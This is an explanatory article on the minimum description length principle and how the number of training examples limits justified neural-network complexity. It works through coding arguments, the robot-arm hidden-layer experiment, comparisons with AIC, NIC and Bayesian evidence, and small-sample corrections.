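# How the number of training examples limits network complexity under minimum description length

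## Describing data and a network in bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle chooses between models of the same data by selecting the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data in bits, including the bits needed to describe the model itself. It was developed from information theory in the 1960s and 1970s and is mainly used in model selection, to decide how complicated a model should be.

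A neural network is one such model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known correct outputs for a set of examples. A network with many weights can capture intricate patterns, but it can also overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the examples that will not recur in new data. The number of training examples, or sample size n, therefore puts some limit on how complex a network it is sensible to choose. Under MDL, a complex network takes more bits to describe than a simple one, so it is preferred only if it shortens the description of the examples by more than those extra bits.

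### A sender and a receiver

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, count bits by imagining two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has n examples, each an input with its correct output. Bob has only the n inputs. Alice wants to send him the outputs, without error, in as few bits as possible. The inputs don't count toward the total, because the network only has to predict outputs from them.

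Alice and Bob may agree on any code, but they must do so before Alice sees the outputs. Otherwise the exercise is trivial, because they could choose a code in which the single digit 1 stands for the entire observed sequence, as Grünwald (2004) points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

Suppose that every input belongs to one of two classes. Without a network, Alice can send Bob one bit per example, 0 for one class and 1 for the other, so 1,000 examples take 1,000 bits. To send fewer bits, she needs Bob to be able to guess the classes. A network trained on her examples would let him guess well, but he cannot train it himself because he does not have the outputs. So Alice sends the network first, and then whatever Bob needs to correct its predictions.

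This is the two-part code. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, described it for neural networks. The sender fits a network whose layout the two sides have agreed on, transmits the weights, and then transmits one correction for each training example. The receiver runs the network on each input, applies the correction, and has the exact output. In Grünwald's notation the total is

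L(H) + L(D|H),

where L is a length in bits, H is the hypothesis (here the network with its weights) and D is the data (here the correct outputs). L(H) is the model cost and L(D|H) the data cost. MDL in its simplest form picks the H with the smallest sum.

### Why an outcome of probability p costs −log₂ p bits

Calculating the length of either description requires a link between bits and probabilities. *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length* (Grünwald, 2000) shows where this link comes from with a small code borrowed from the information theorist Jorma Rissanen. The code writes *a* as 0, *b* as 10 and *c* as 11, so the message *aabac* becomes 0010011. A reader can decode it without commas because no codeword is the beginning of another.

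That property limits the number of short codewords. Once a has the codeword 0, no other codeword can start with 0, so a uses up half of all possible strings. The two-bit codewords for b and c use up a quarter each, which leaves nothing over. In general, a codeword of length L uses up a share 2^(−L), and the shares cannot add up to more than one. Probabilities have the same constraint, so any code corresponds to a probability distribution in which an outcome with a codeword of length L has probability 2^(−L). Conversely, for any distribution there is a code that uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. If the outcomes occur with those probabilities, no other code is shorter on average.

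Each side of a fair coin has probability ½, so encoding a toss takes −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If a coin instead lands heads one time in five, heads takes −log₂ 0.2 ≈ 2.32 bits and tails takes −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32 bits. Tails comes up four times as often, so the average is about 0.72 bits per toss, and 10,000 tosses take about 7,200 bits, compared with 10,000 bits using a code for a fair coin. Alice can't send a fraction of a bit, but she can build one code for the whole sequence of tosses, so she rounds up only once and adds at most one bit to the message.

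Savings like this are unlikely unless the data contain some regularity. There are 2^n possible sequences of n tosses and far fewer short descriptions, so a code can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of the sequences by more than k bits. For a fair coin, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million, whatever code Alice and Bob chose in advance.

### The training loss is a code length

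A network that sorts inputs into two classes usually produces a probability for each class. If it assigns probability 0.9 to the correct class, Alice needs 0.15 bits to tell Bob which class is correct. At 0.5 she needs one bit, the same as without the network. At 0.01 the network is confidently wrong, and she needs 6.6 bits. The description length of the data is the sum of these numbers over the n examples.

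Anyone who trains such networks already computes this sum. The standard training loss for classification, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and Blier and Ollivier note that minimising it is the same as minimising the description length of the outputs. Software generally reports the loss as an average in natural logarithms, so multiplying by n and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the total in bits. An average loss of 0.10 on 1,000 two-class examples comes to 144 bits, compared with 1,000 bits without a network.

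For numerical outputs, the counterpart is the squared error. Hinton and van Camp round each discrepancy between the network's output and the correct output to a fine fixed width, then code it assuming that discrepancies follow a bell curve centred on zero. The code length is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is a constant plus the squared discrepancy divided by twice the variance. The sum of squared errors is therefore, up to constants, a number of bits (or nats, if the logarithms are natural).

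### What the network itself costs

The same conversion works for the weights. If Alice and Bob also code the weights with a bell curve centred on zero, a weight near zero takes fewer bits than a large one. The description length of the weights is then a constant plus a multiple of the sum of their squares. Practitioners had for years added this squared-weight penalty to the training loss, under the name of weight decay, because it improved performance on new data. Hinton and van Camp took that success as support for the coding view.

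More generally, describing a network in L(H) bits acts like giving it a prior probability of 2^(−L(H)), the probability that Alice and Bob attach to it before any outputs arrive. The total description length is then −log₂ of the product of this prior and the probability that the network gives to the data. The network with the shortest total description has the largest product, so by Bayes' rule it is the most probable network given the data. If one network takes 40 bits to describe and another takes 50, the ten extra bits amount to prior odds of 2^10, or 1,024, to 1 against the second network. It must give the observed outputs a probability more than 1,024 times higher to have the shorter total description. The correspondence is only arithmetical, and Grünwald stresses that using a code does not commit anyone to the belief that the matching probability distribution produced the data.

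Given a network, probability theory more or less determines how to encode the outputs, but it does not determine how to encode the network itself. The same network can have a short description under one code and a long one under another. The most obvious code, 32 bits per weight as in ordinary computer storage, takes 32 million bits for a network with a million weights, more than the network could save in encoding a modest set of labels.

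Much of that length is unnecessary precision. A weight that can move a good deal without changing the predictions doesn't need to be stated to eight digits. Hinton and van Camp found a way to count only the precision that matters, known as the bits-back argument. Training gives Alice a spread of acceptable values for each weight, and she uses a string of random bits to pick the exact value she sends. Once Bob has the weights and the corrections, he can reconstruct all the outputs, rerun Alice's training procedure, recover the same spread, and work out which random bits she used. Since he has received those bits too, they are subtracted from the message length. More bits are subtracted for a weight with a wide spread, so it adds very little to the total. The net length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution (Alice's spread) lies from another (the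 distribution the two agreed on for coding weights). Later work calls this the variational code, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) treats it as one form of the two-part code.

### Sending the examples one at a time

The prequential code avoids sending the weights. It sends the outputs one at a time, coding each with a model trained on the earlier outputs, which Bob already has. The name is short for "predictive sequential", and the approach goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid in 1984.

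Grünwald gives an example with three coin tosses, 0, 0 and 1. The model is a coin of unknown bias. Alice and Bob estimate the bias with Laplace's rule, adding one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1 to the counts of tosses so far and taking the proportions.

| Toss to send | Tosses Bob already has | Probability the model gives it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.585 |
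| 1 | 0, 0 | 1/4 | 2 |

The total is 3.585 bits. Alice never tells Bob the bias of the coin. He computes each estimate himself from the tosses he has decoded, and he gets the same estimate as Alice because they follow the same rule. The rule includes imaginary tosses because, with raw proportions, the estimated probability of a 1 would be zero after two 0s, and encoding a 1 on the third toss would take infinitely many bits.

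The procedure is the same with a network in place of the coin. Alice codes the first output with the untrained network. She and Bob then each train on the first example, and Alice codes the second output with the trained network. They train on the first two examples before she codes the third output, and continue this way through the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, say that the two must share the architecture, the starting weights, the training algorithm with its settings, and the inputs beforehand. Training usually involves some randomness, so they also need a common random seed. Bob's network then has the same weights as Alice's at every step, and she never has to send them. Retraining after each example would be very slow for a large network, so in practice researchers send the outputs in blocks and retrain between blocks.

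The description of the network still takes up bits, but they are now part of the code for the early examples, which Alice has to send while the model still predicts badly. In the coin example, Laplace's rule applied to all three tosses gives a 1 probability 2/5. If Bob had known that bias from the start, the three tosses would have taken 2.796 bits. The remaining 0.79 bits come from having to learn the bias along the way. Blier and Ollivier interpret the same difference, for a network, as the amount of information about the data that the trained weights contain. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) plots the number of bits needed for each new example against the number of examples already seen. The description length of the final network is the area between the falling curve and the level at which it settles.

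Alice encodes outputs rather than weights, so it is not obvious that the area measures the network's description length. Yang and colleagues describe this interpretation as a heuristic that nobody had made rigorous, and they proved one version of it. For networks that fit their training outputs almost perfectly, the expected area is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, under a code matched to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce.

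### Where the principle came from

The idea of judging a model by the length of a message predates the name "minimum description length". Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that the best model of a sequence is the shortest computer program that prints it. No general method can find that program, so practical versions of the idea use more limited codes.

Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, argued that the best way to sort objects into natural classes is the one that allows the briefest record of all the measurements. Their message first describes the classes, then gives each object's class and its deviations from what is typical of that class. Adding classes shortens the second part but lengthens the first, so the total length reaches a minimum at some definite number of classes, and no one has to choose that number by hand. On measurements of 217 seal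 skulls from six species, their program produced seven classes. These matched the male and female groups of the better-represented species fairly closely, although the program could not tell two of the species apart.

Rissanen developed the principle largely independently, in the form that statisticians adopted. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), he applied it to time series, choosing both the number of parameters in a model and their values by minimising the description length. Hinton and van Camp applied the method to neural networks fifteen years later.

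Wallace and Boulton also noticed that the two parts of their message grow at different rates. The class descriptions grow at most logarithmically with the number of objects, because a larger sample justifies slightly more precise figures. The list of individual objects grows in proportion to their number and soon makes up most of the message. A two-part description of a network behaves the same way. Alice states the network only once, but the length of the data description is a sum with one term per example, so for a given network, twice as many examples take roughly twice as many bits.

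## Choosing a hidden layer from 100 examples: the robot-arm experiment

Since the code length of the data grows with the sample and that of the model hardly does, the best size for a network should depend on the number of examples. Te Brake, Kok and Vitányi (1994), in *Model Selection for Neural Networks*, used MDL to find the best size for a small network with 100 training examples. The network had to learn where the hand of a robot arm ends up when its joints turn. Gao, Li and Vitányi (2000) gave a full account of the experiment in *Applying MDL to learn best model granularity*. Granularity is their word for how detailed a model is, for example how many nodes a network has. The preprint, *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, describes a slightly different code with the same result.

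### The arm and the networks

The arm has two stiff limbs, of lengths 2 and 1.3, and moves in a flat plane. A joint at the origin holds one end of the first limb, and another joint connects the limbs. If the first limb makes an angle θ₁ with the horizontal and the second makes an angle θ₂ with the first, the hand is at

y₁ = 2 cos θ₁ + 1.3 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y₂ = 2 sin θ₁ + 1.3 sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

For example, when θ₁ = 90° and θ₂ = 30°, the hand is at about (−0.65, 3.13). The researchers generated examples from these formulas and added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of magnitude 0.05 to the outputs.

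They wanted networks that could extrapolate, so they took the training angles from two separate patches. In both patches θ₂ lay between 30° and 150°, while θ₁ lay between 90° and 150° in one and between 180° and 240° in the other. In the test set, θ₁ ran from 0° to 270° and θ₂ from 0° to 180°. The patches cover about 30% of the test range, so if the test angles were spread evenly, about 70% of the test examples fell outside the patches.

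Each network had two inputs for the angles, one layer of hidden nodes, and two outputs for the coordinates. A hidden node multiplies each angle by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. The outputs are weighted sums of the hidden nodes' values, so each extra node adds one more S-shaped curve for approximating the arm's sines and cosines. The researchers trained networks with every number of hidden nodes from 2 to 15, each for a million training cycles. They did some checking and found that performance was generally close to its best by then.

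### The price of a node and of a wrong example

Gao and colleagues start from a code for any network of k nodes and m connections. The code first gives k, using log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k bits so that the receiver can tell where the number ends. It then gives k biases of l bits each, k(k − 1) bits for which nodes connect to which, and m weights of l bits each.

Every candidate network for the robot arm has the same layout, so the sender need not describe the connections. Stating k, the number of hidden nodes, takes less than 8 bits even for 15 nodes, and the researchers ignored it. The description then consists of five numbers for each hidden node: two incoming weights, two outgoing weights and a bias. At 16 bits per number, each hidden node takes 80 bits and a network with seven of them takes 560.

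For the data cost, the researchers ran the network on each training input and measured the distance between its output and the correct position. If the distance was below a small fixed cut-off, they treated the example as correct and it cost nothing. Otherwise they added its correct output to a list, at 32 bits for each of the two coordinates. With e examples outside the cut-off, the total description length is

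80k + 64e bits.

On a random training set of 100 examples, the total description length was shortest at seven hidden nodes. To find the size that worked best, the researchers then trained networks of every size on thirty random training sets of 100 examples each and averaged the squared errors. Training error kept falling as they added nodes, but test error fell only up to eight hidden nodes and then rose. MDL came within one node of the best size using only the training examples.

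The formula also gives some idea of how close the decision was. Each additional node adds 80 bits to the description, and each additional example brought inside the cut-off saves 64. A node therefore shortens the description only if it brings in at least two examples, so the seventh node must have brought in at least two and the eighth at most one. If the eighth had brought in two, eight nodes would have had a shorter description than seven.

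In the journal version, each node takes only 64 bits because the code leaves out the bias. Each wrong example adds 32 bits, which Gao and colleagues describe as the bits needed to encode its two input angles. An extra node now leaves the total description length unchanged if it corrects two more examples. Each network trained for 100,000 cycles instead of a million. MDL again selected seven nodes, while eight did best on the test set. This is mildly reassuring, although the choice depends only on the ratio of bits per node to bits per wrong example, which rose from just 1.25 to 2.

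### The same code at other sample sizes

The experiment did not vary the number of examples, so the following is calculated from the preprint's description lengths, not measured. An extra node must correct the network's errors on two examples to be worth adding, whether n is 10, 100 or 1,000. Those two examples are 20%, 2% and 0.2% of the sample, respectively.

| Examples (n) | Cost of listing every output | Hidden nodes that cost as much | Share an extra node must rescue |
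|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 640 bits | 8 | 20% |
| 100 | 6,400 bits | 80 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 64,000 bits | 800 | 0.2% |

With 10 examples, an eight-node network that gets every one right takes exactly as many bits as listing the outputs. A seven-node network shortens the description only if it gets at least nine of the ten right. With 100 examples, the same seven-node network still needs to get only nine right to shorten the description, and with 1,000 its 560 bits are less than 1% of the length of the list.

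As an invented example, suppose that a five-node network leaves 20% of the examples outside the cut-off and a seven-node network leaves 10%. With 10 examples, the smaller network takes 400 + 128 = 528 bits and the larger one takes 560 + 64 = 624, so the smaller one is preferred. With 100 examples, the larger network is preferred because it takes 1,200 bits and the smaller one takes 1,680. With 1,000 examples, the larger takes 6,960 bits and the smaller takes 13,200. The totals are equal at 25 examples.

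In practice the rates would not stay fixed, because a small training set is easier to fit. Ten examples contain 20 output coordinates, and a network with four hidden nodes has 20 adjustable numbers, so its 320 bits might well be enough to bring all ten examples inside the cut-off. This would push the choice at small n even lower.

Gao and colleagues describe this dependence on sample size as exactly right. They argue that a small sample favours simple models and that the size of the training set has to justify any further complexity. As the training set grows, they expect the smallest network with low error on it to stabilise and to predict well. They introduce this claim with the word "intuitively", and an experiment with a single sample size can't test it. The claim isn't obvious for the robot arm. No finite number of S-shaped curves reproduces a cosine exactly, so another node may always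 improve the fit slightly, and in a large enough sample that could be enough to correct two examples. Proving that the network's size stabilises requires assumptions about the data and the candidate networks.

### How much rests on the code

Gao and colleagues write in their abstract that the number of nodes chosen by MDL was found "to coincide with the best value found experimentally". In the body of the article, MDL chooses seven nodes and the best experimental value is eight. The difference is small, but with only fourteen candidates, a size picked at random would be within one node of the best about one time in five. The seven also comes from one training set, while the eight comes from an average over thirty. Since adding or removing one example can change MDL's choice, it would have been useful to know how much that choice varied across the thirty sets.

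The 16 bits per weight are a convention. At 8 bits per weight, a node would take 40 bits to describe, and rescuing one example would save enough bits to justify it. At 32 bits, the node would take 160 bits and would have to rescue three examples. The experiment doesn't show that the arm needs 16-bit weights, and it keeps the same precision for every sample size, although more examples would justify more precise weights. A year earlier, Hinton and van Camp had shown how to count only the precision that a weight needs.

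The cut-off matters at least as much, and Gao and colleagues give no value for it. No network can predict the noise in the targets. If 0.05 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, the noise alone moves the target by more than a distance r with probability exp(−r²/0.005). With a cut-off of 0.15, a network that had captured the arm's geometry perfectly would still get about 1 example in 100 wrong. It would get about 14 wrong with a cut-off of 0.10 and 61 with 0.05. A tight cut-off leaves many examples that a larger network can get right only by fitting noise, while a loose one makes small networks look sufficient.

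Counting wrong examples without measuring how wrong they are introduces another distortion. An output just outside the cut-off adds 64 bits, the same as one on the far side of the plane, while one just inside adds none. Under Hinton and van Camp's bell-curve code, the number of bits rises smoothly with the error in either direction, and a coordinate three standard deviations off takes 6.5 bits more than one that is exactly right.

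Sixty-four bits is also a lot for a single position. Apart from noise, the hand is never more than 3.3 units from the fixed joint. A disc of radius 3.3 has about 1,100 times the area of a disc of radius 0.1, so stating a position to within 0.1 takes only about 10 bits. If a wrong example took 10 bits, an 80-bit node would have to correct eight examples to offset its own length, and the shortest total could only have come at seven nodes or fewer. But the code for the weights may well also be too long, which pushes the choice toward fewer nodes. Gao and colleagues warn, when discussing another experiment in the same article, that the method will choose models that are too simple or too complicated unless the code for the model and the code for the errors are about equally efficient.

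The other experiment, on handwriting, stored example characters from one writer as sequences of points and used MDL with 186 training drawings to choose the spacing between the points. The description was shortest at a spacing of 8. On 62 newly drawn characters, spacings of 5, 6 and 7 all gave perfect recognition. Wider spacing means a simpler model, so in both experiments MDL chose a model slightly simpler than the best one. Two cases are too few to establish a bias, but they fit the suspicion that these codes used slightly too many bits to describe the model.

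The researchers found the best hidden-layer size by testing on a wider range of angles than the training data covered, so their result is about extrapolation. Beyond that size, the error rose more steeply on this test set than on angles from the same patches as the training data, where it rose only slightly. For predictions within the training region, which is the more usual test, a network several nodes too large would have done little harm, so choosing the size accurately with MDL would have mattered less.

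### Against AIC and NIC

MDL had competitors for the job of choosing a hidden layer. Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, is a standard statistical rule that estimates how well a model will do on new data by adding a penalty to its training loss. With the loss measured in nats and summed over the examples, the penalty is simply the number of parameters. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, extended AIC to neural networks. Their criterion, NIC, is

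average training loss + (1/n) tr(GQ⁻¹),

where G measures how much the gradient of the loss varies from example to example, Q measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, and tr is the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. If the loss is the negative log probability and some setting of the weights matches the true process exactly, G and Q are equal. The trace is then the number of parameters and NIC reduces to AIC. Murata and colleagues designed the general form for cases where no setting matches exactly. The robot arm is one of them.

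AIC adds 5 nats, or about 7.2 bits, for a hidden node with five parameters, compared with 80 bits in the MDL code. The rest of the total differs too, because AIC measures the size of every error. If the standard deviation of the noise is known to be 0.05, AIC selects the larger network as soon as the extra node lowers the total squared error on the training set by 0.025. That is 5% of the roughly 0.5 that noise alone contributes over 100 examples.

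NIC can compare two networks only when one contains the other as a special case, a restriction that Murata and colleagues say is still not well recognised. The training loss on any one sample of n examples differs from the true loss by a random amount of order 1/√n, much larger than the penalty, which is of order 1/n. With 100 examples, 1/√n is 0.1 and 1/n is 0.01. When one network contains the other, the random part is common to both and cancels, but this doesn't happen for networks with unrelated designs. Networks with hidden layers of different sizes meet the condition, since setting a node's weights to zero turns a larger network into a smaller one.

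Te Brake and colleagues compared MDL with these criteria on the arm. Gao and colleagues report, without giving figures, that MDL's performance was "better or competitive" in what they call admittedly limited experiments. Three years after the experiment, Amari and Murata (1997), in *Statistical analysis of regularization constant*, cited the te Brake report but concluded that NIC was superior, based on an analysis of what happens as samples grow large. They were choosing the strength of a penalty on the weights, not the number of hidden nodes, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Each group's results also favoured its own method, and the evidence that MDL beats its rivals on the robot arm is thin.

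### MacKay's Bayesian study of the arm

The robot-arm problem came from MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), which Gao and colleagues credit as their inspiration. MacKay ranked networks by their evidence, the probability that a network design gives to the training outputs when averaged over all the weights it might have. The evidence has no separate term for complexity, but a flexible design spreads its probability over many possible data sets and so gives less to any particular one.

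Coin tosses show how the choice of model depends on the sample. Laplace's rule, which amounts to treating every bias as equally likely beforehand, needs 3.585 bits to encode the tosses 0, 0, 1. The simpler fair-coin model needs only 3. For ten tosses with two 1s, the fair-coin model needs 10 bits and Laplace's rule needs 8.95, so the extra flexibility now shortens the code.

MacKay found that a network's evidence correlated well with its ability to generalise, provided that the models were well matched to the problem. He also reported that the approach helps to detect poor assumptions in a model. The need for well-matched models limits the method, because a network's evidence depends on the researcher's prior assumptions about its weights, much as the total description length in MDL depends on the choice of code.

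Gao and colleagues gave conflicting accounts of how close their approach was to MacKay's. In the preprint they write that a description in bits can in principle be turned back into a Bayesian calculation, with the model's code as the prior. In the journal version they call that impression incorrect, arguing that the number of bits used for the errors need not correspond to a proper probability when the data are untypical of the model. Their code has a more basic problem of this kind. It uses zero bits for an example inside the cut-off, which corresponds to a probability of 1 and leaves no probability for the examples outside it. The sender can fix this by also stating which examples are on the list. If 10 of the 100 are wrong, this takes about 44 bits, compared with 640 for their outputs.

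## How much complexity a data set can pay for

The two invented robot-arm networks had equal totals at 25 examples, and a short formula gives the corresponding number for any pair of networks. Suppose that a network takes K bits to describe and that each example then takes r bits on average. The total description length for n examples is

K + n·r.

Compare a simple network, with model cost K₁ and rate r₁, and a complex one with a higher model cost K₂ and a lower rate r₂. Their totals are equal when K₁ + n·r₁ = K₂ + n·r₂, which gives

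n = (K₂ − K₁) / (r₁ − r₂).

The crossover size is the number of extra bits needed to describe the complex network divided by the number of bits it saves on each example. For the robot-arm pair, 160 extra bits divided by 6.4 bits saved per example gives a crossover size of 25 examples. The complex network has the shorter total description length only when the sample is larger than that.

### Three networks and two crossovers

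In a task with two equally common classes, sending the labels without a network takes one bit per example. Suppose a small network takes 200 bits to describe and reduces this to 0.50 bits per example. A medium one takes 1,000 bits and reduces it to 0.30, and a large one takes 6,000 bits and reduces it to 0.25. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical, since each improvement is smaller than the last and adds more bits to the network's description.

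| Examples (n) | Labels alone | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **100** | 250 | 1,030 | 6,025 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **700** | 1,300 | 6,250 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | **2,200** | **2,200** | 7,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,200 | **4,000** | 8,500 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,200 | **31,000** | **31,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,200 | 301,000 | **256,000** |

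With fewer than 400 examples, the total description is shortest without a network. Between 400 and 4,000 examples, the small network gives the shortest total. The medium network takes 800 more bits to describe than the small one but saves 0.20 bits per example, so it becomes the better choice above 4,000 examples. The large network takes 5,000 more bits than the medium one and saves only another 0.05 bits per example, so it becomes the better choice above 100,000.

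Some networks are never the best choice at any sample size. A fourth network that takes 3,000 bits and leaves 0.29 bits per example would overtake the medium network only at 200,000 examples, but the large network already has the shortest total from 100,000 examples on. Under MDL, a network between two others in size is chosen only if it also fits the data well enough for its size.

The formula uses averages, so it gives only an approximate crossover point for any one sample. Suppose the large network saves an average of 0.05 bits per example over the medium one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. Over 100,000 examples, the total saving then has a standard deviation of about 158 bits, which equals the average saving on about 3,200 examples. The crossover could easily come a few thousand examples earlier or later than the formula predicts.

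### More data justify more precise weights

The model's description length K varies slightly with n, because the best precision for stating a weight depends on n. If Alice tells Bob that the coin's probability of heads is 0.25 instead of the true 0.20, her code for the tosses wastes about 0.01 bits per toss, which is 1 bit over 100 tosses and 101 bits over 10,000. Stating the probability more precisely takes a few more bits, which is hardly worthwhile for 100 tosses but clearly worthwhile for 10,000.

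Grünwald, Kontkanen and colleagues (1998), in *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling*, set out the trade-off, following a calculation that Wallace and Freeman published in 1987. The sender rounds the parameter to a grid of values with spacing d. Halving the spacing doubles the number of grid values, so it adds one bit to the description of the parameter. Rounding shifts the parameter by up to d/2 in either direction, and the average squared shift is d²/12. This lengthens the description of the data by about d²·n·I/24 nats. Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of a typical example falls as the parameter moves away from its best value. The sum of the two costs is smallest when

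d² = 12 / (n·I).

For the coin, I is 1/(0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25. The best spacing is therefore about 0.14 for 100 tosses and 0.014 for 10,000, so the grid grows from about 7 steps to about 72. Stating the bias takes 3.3 more bits with 10,000 tosses than with 100.

The best spacing shrinks like 1/√n, so describing one parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant, and describing k parameters takes (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant. Each doubling of n therefore adds half a bit per parameter. Rounding lengthens the description of the data by half a nat per parameter, about 0.7 bits, at every sample size. The exact spacing matters little. A grid twice as coarse as the best one adds 1.2 bits per parameter to the total, and one twice as fine adds 0.5.

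A cleverer code can't avoid these extra bits. Rissanen proved in 1984 that anyone who doesn't know the true distribution wastes about (k/2) log n bits on average, except in special cases, such as when the sender happens to guess the true parameters in advance. *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* restates the theorem.

Adding this penalty to the code length of the data gives the criterion that Rissanen published in 1978. In the same year, Gideon Schwarz derived a criterion of the same form from Bayes' rule, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Some people therefore came to treat MDL and BIC as the same thing, but Grünwald and colleagues reject this because the half-log formula is only one early version of MDL. AIC's penalty is one nat (1.44 bits) per parameter whatever the sample size, and the half-log penalty exceeds it from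 eight examples on. For the five numbers in a robot-arm node, the half-log penalty is about 17 bits at n = 100, compared with the 80 bits that the researchers used.

| Examples (n) | Bits per parameter | Saving per example that one more parameter needs | Parameters that a saving of 0.01 bits per example offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.32 | 0.033 bits | 0 |
| 10,000 | 6.64 | 0.00066 bits | 15 |
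| 1,000,000 | 9.97 | 0.00001 bits | 1,003 |

When a data set grows from 100 examples to a million, the number of bits needed to encode each parameter triples, but those bits are spread over 10,000 times as many examples. An improvement in fit per example that is too small to justify one parameter at n = 100 can therefore justify a thousand at n = 1,000,000.

With the growing cost, the crossover size is the n at which

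n / log₂ n = (k₂ − k₁) / 2(r₁ − r₂).

If the three invented networks have 20, 100 and 600 parameters, the fixed numbers of bits used above to describe them amount to ten bits per parameter. Under the half-log formula, the crossovers move from 4,000 examples to about 2,200, and from 100,000 to about 82,000. They come earlier because the formula uses half of log₂ n bits per parameter, which is less than ten until n reaches about a million.

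### A ceiling on network size

A network that takes more bits to describe than the labels themselves can't give the shortest total description, however well it predicts. *On Stochastic Complexity and Admissible Models for Neural Network Classifiers* (Smyth, 1990) used this to rule out networks before training them. Listing n labels without using the inputs takes n·H bits, where H is the entropy of the classes, or the average number of bits per label. For two equally common classes, H is one bit. Smyth calls a network admissible if describing it takes no more bits than the shortest total description found so far, which starts at n·H.

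The model cost of an ordinary network was hard to calculate, so Smyth used a rule-based network. Each hidden unit tests for a combination of input features and has a link to the outputs. The unit needs ½ log₂ n bits for the weight of its link and at least log₂ q + 1 bits to state what it tests, where q is the number of yes-or-no inputs. The number of hidden units must then be less than

n·H / (½ log₂ n + log₂ q + 1).

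The data came from 439 breast-cancer patients. A physician had scored nine features of a needle sample from each patient, such as how uniform the cells were in size, and a later examination had established whether the lump was benign or malignant. The two outcomes were almost equally common. With q = 9, each unit takes at least 8.56 bits, so the ceiling is 51 hidden units (439 / 8.56).

The algorithm added hidden units one at a time, and each shorter total description length lowered the limit on how many units were worth trying. At 5 units, the limit was 21. The total reached a minimum at 12 units, when the limit was 16, so only networks with 13 to 16 units could still have given a shorter total. The 12-unit network correctly classified 94 of 96 patients who were not in the training data.

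The formula also gives rough totals. A ceiling of 16 units means the shortest description was between 137 and 146 bits long. The 12 units account for at least 103 of those bits, which leaves at most about 43 for all 439 diagnoses, or a tenth of a bit each.

If the inputs and the class balance stay the same, the ceiling is about 7 hidden units for 50 patients and about 485 for 5,000. With 100 times as many patients, the ceiling rises only 68-fold because each unit's weight needs more precision.

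Smyth described the ceiling as a sanity check, and it is loose, since the chosen network was less than a quarter of the largest size it allowed. But it seems too strict for ordinary networks. At half of log₂ n bits per weight, 100 two-class labels could justify at most 30 weights, and 10,000 labels about 1,500. Smyth judged the (k/2) log n penalty too large for multi-layer networks. He cited the mathematician George Cybenko, who had pointed out that successful networks had far more parameters than a statistical analysis of their training data could justify. Smyth's explanation was that the data justify stating each weight only to a limited precision.

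### Where the formula fails in small samples

The half-log formula leaves out everything that doesn't grow with n, so it assigns the same complexity to any two models with the same number of parameters. Normalised maximum likelihood gives an exact measure. It is based on the highest probability that the model can give to each possible data set of size n. The model's complexity is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. For three tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the sequences 000 and 111 each contribute 1, since a completely biased coin makes them certain. The other six contribute 4/27 each. The sum is 2.89 and the complexity is 1.53 bits, compared with 0.79 from the half-log formula. A model that assumes a fair coin has no adjustable parameter, so its probabilities add up to 1 and its complexity is zero.

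*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two economic theories of how people value gambles, each with two parameters. In expected utility, both parameters bend the same curve and partly duplicate each other. In dual theory, they control separate features, so the theory can match a wider range of behaviour. For 50 valuations, the half-log formula gives both theories a complexity of 3.91 nats, but normalised maximum likelihood gives 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for dual theory. Cueva simulated 10,000 data sets of this size from each theory. When expected utility had generated the data, BIC, which uses the half-log formula, picked it only 48% of the time, because dual theory often fitted the noise better. Normalised maximum likelihood picked it 99% of the time.

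The sum over all possible data sets is usually too long to calculate. Rissanen's approximation from 1996 keeps a half-log term and adds a constant for the model's shape:

(k/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

The integral runs over all parameter values θ and roughly measures how many distinguishable distributions the model contains. The approximation is very close for a simple model, such as a coin of unknown bias. For 10,000 tosses, *Keep it Simple Stupid*, by Roos and Zou, gives a complexity of 6.977 bits, and the approximation gives 6.965.

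For other models, the constant can reverse the order of complexity. Navarro (2004), in *A Note on the Applied Use of MDL Approximations*, compared two models of how people forget a list of words. In the exponential model, the chance of recalling a word after time t is a·exp(−bt). A three-parameter model, a·exp(−bt^w), contains the exponential one as the special case w = 1. It can never fit worse, so any sound measure has to give it the higher complexity. But the integral was 8.08 for the two-parameter model and only 0.44 for the three-parameter one, and the difference between their logarithms outweighed the extra half-log term until n reached 2,096. All 77 data sets under study were smaller than that, so the approximation would have selected the three-parameter model for every one of them, regardless of the data.

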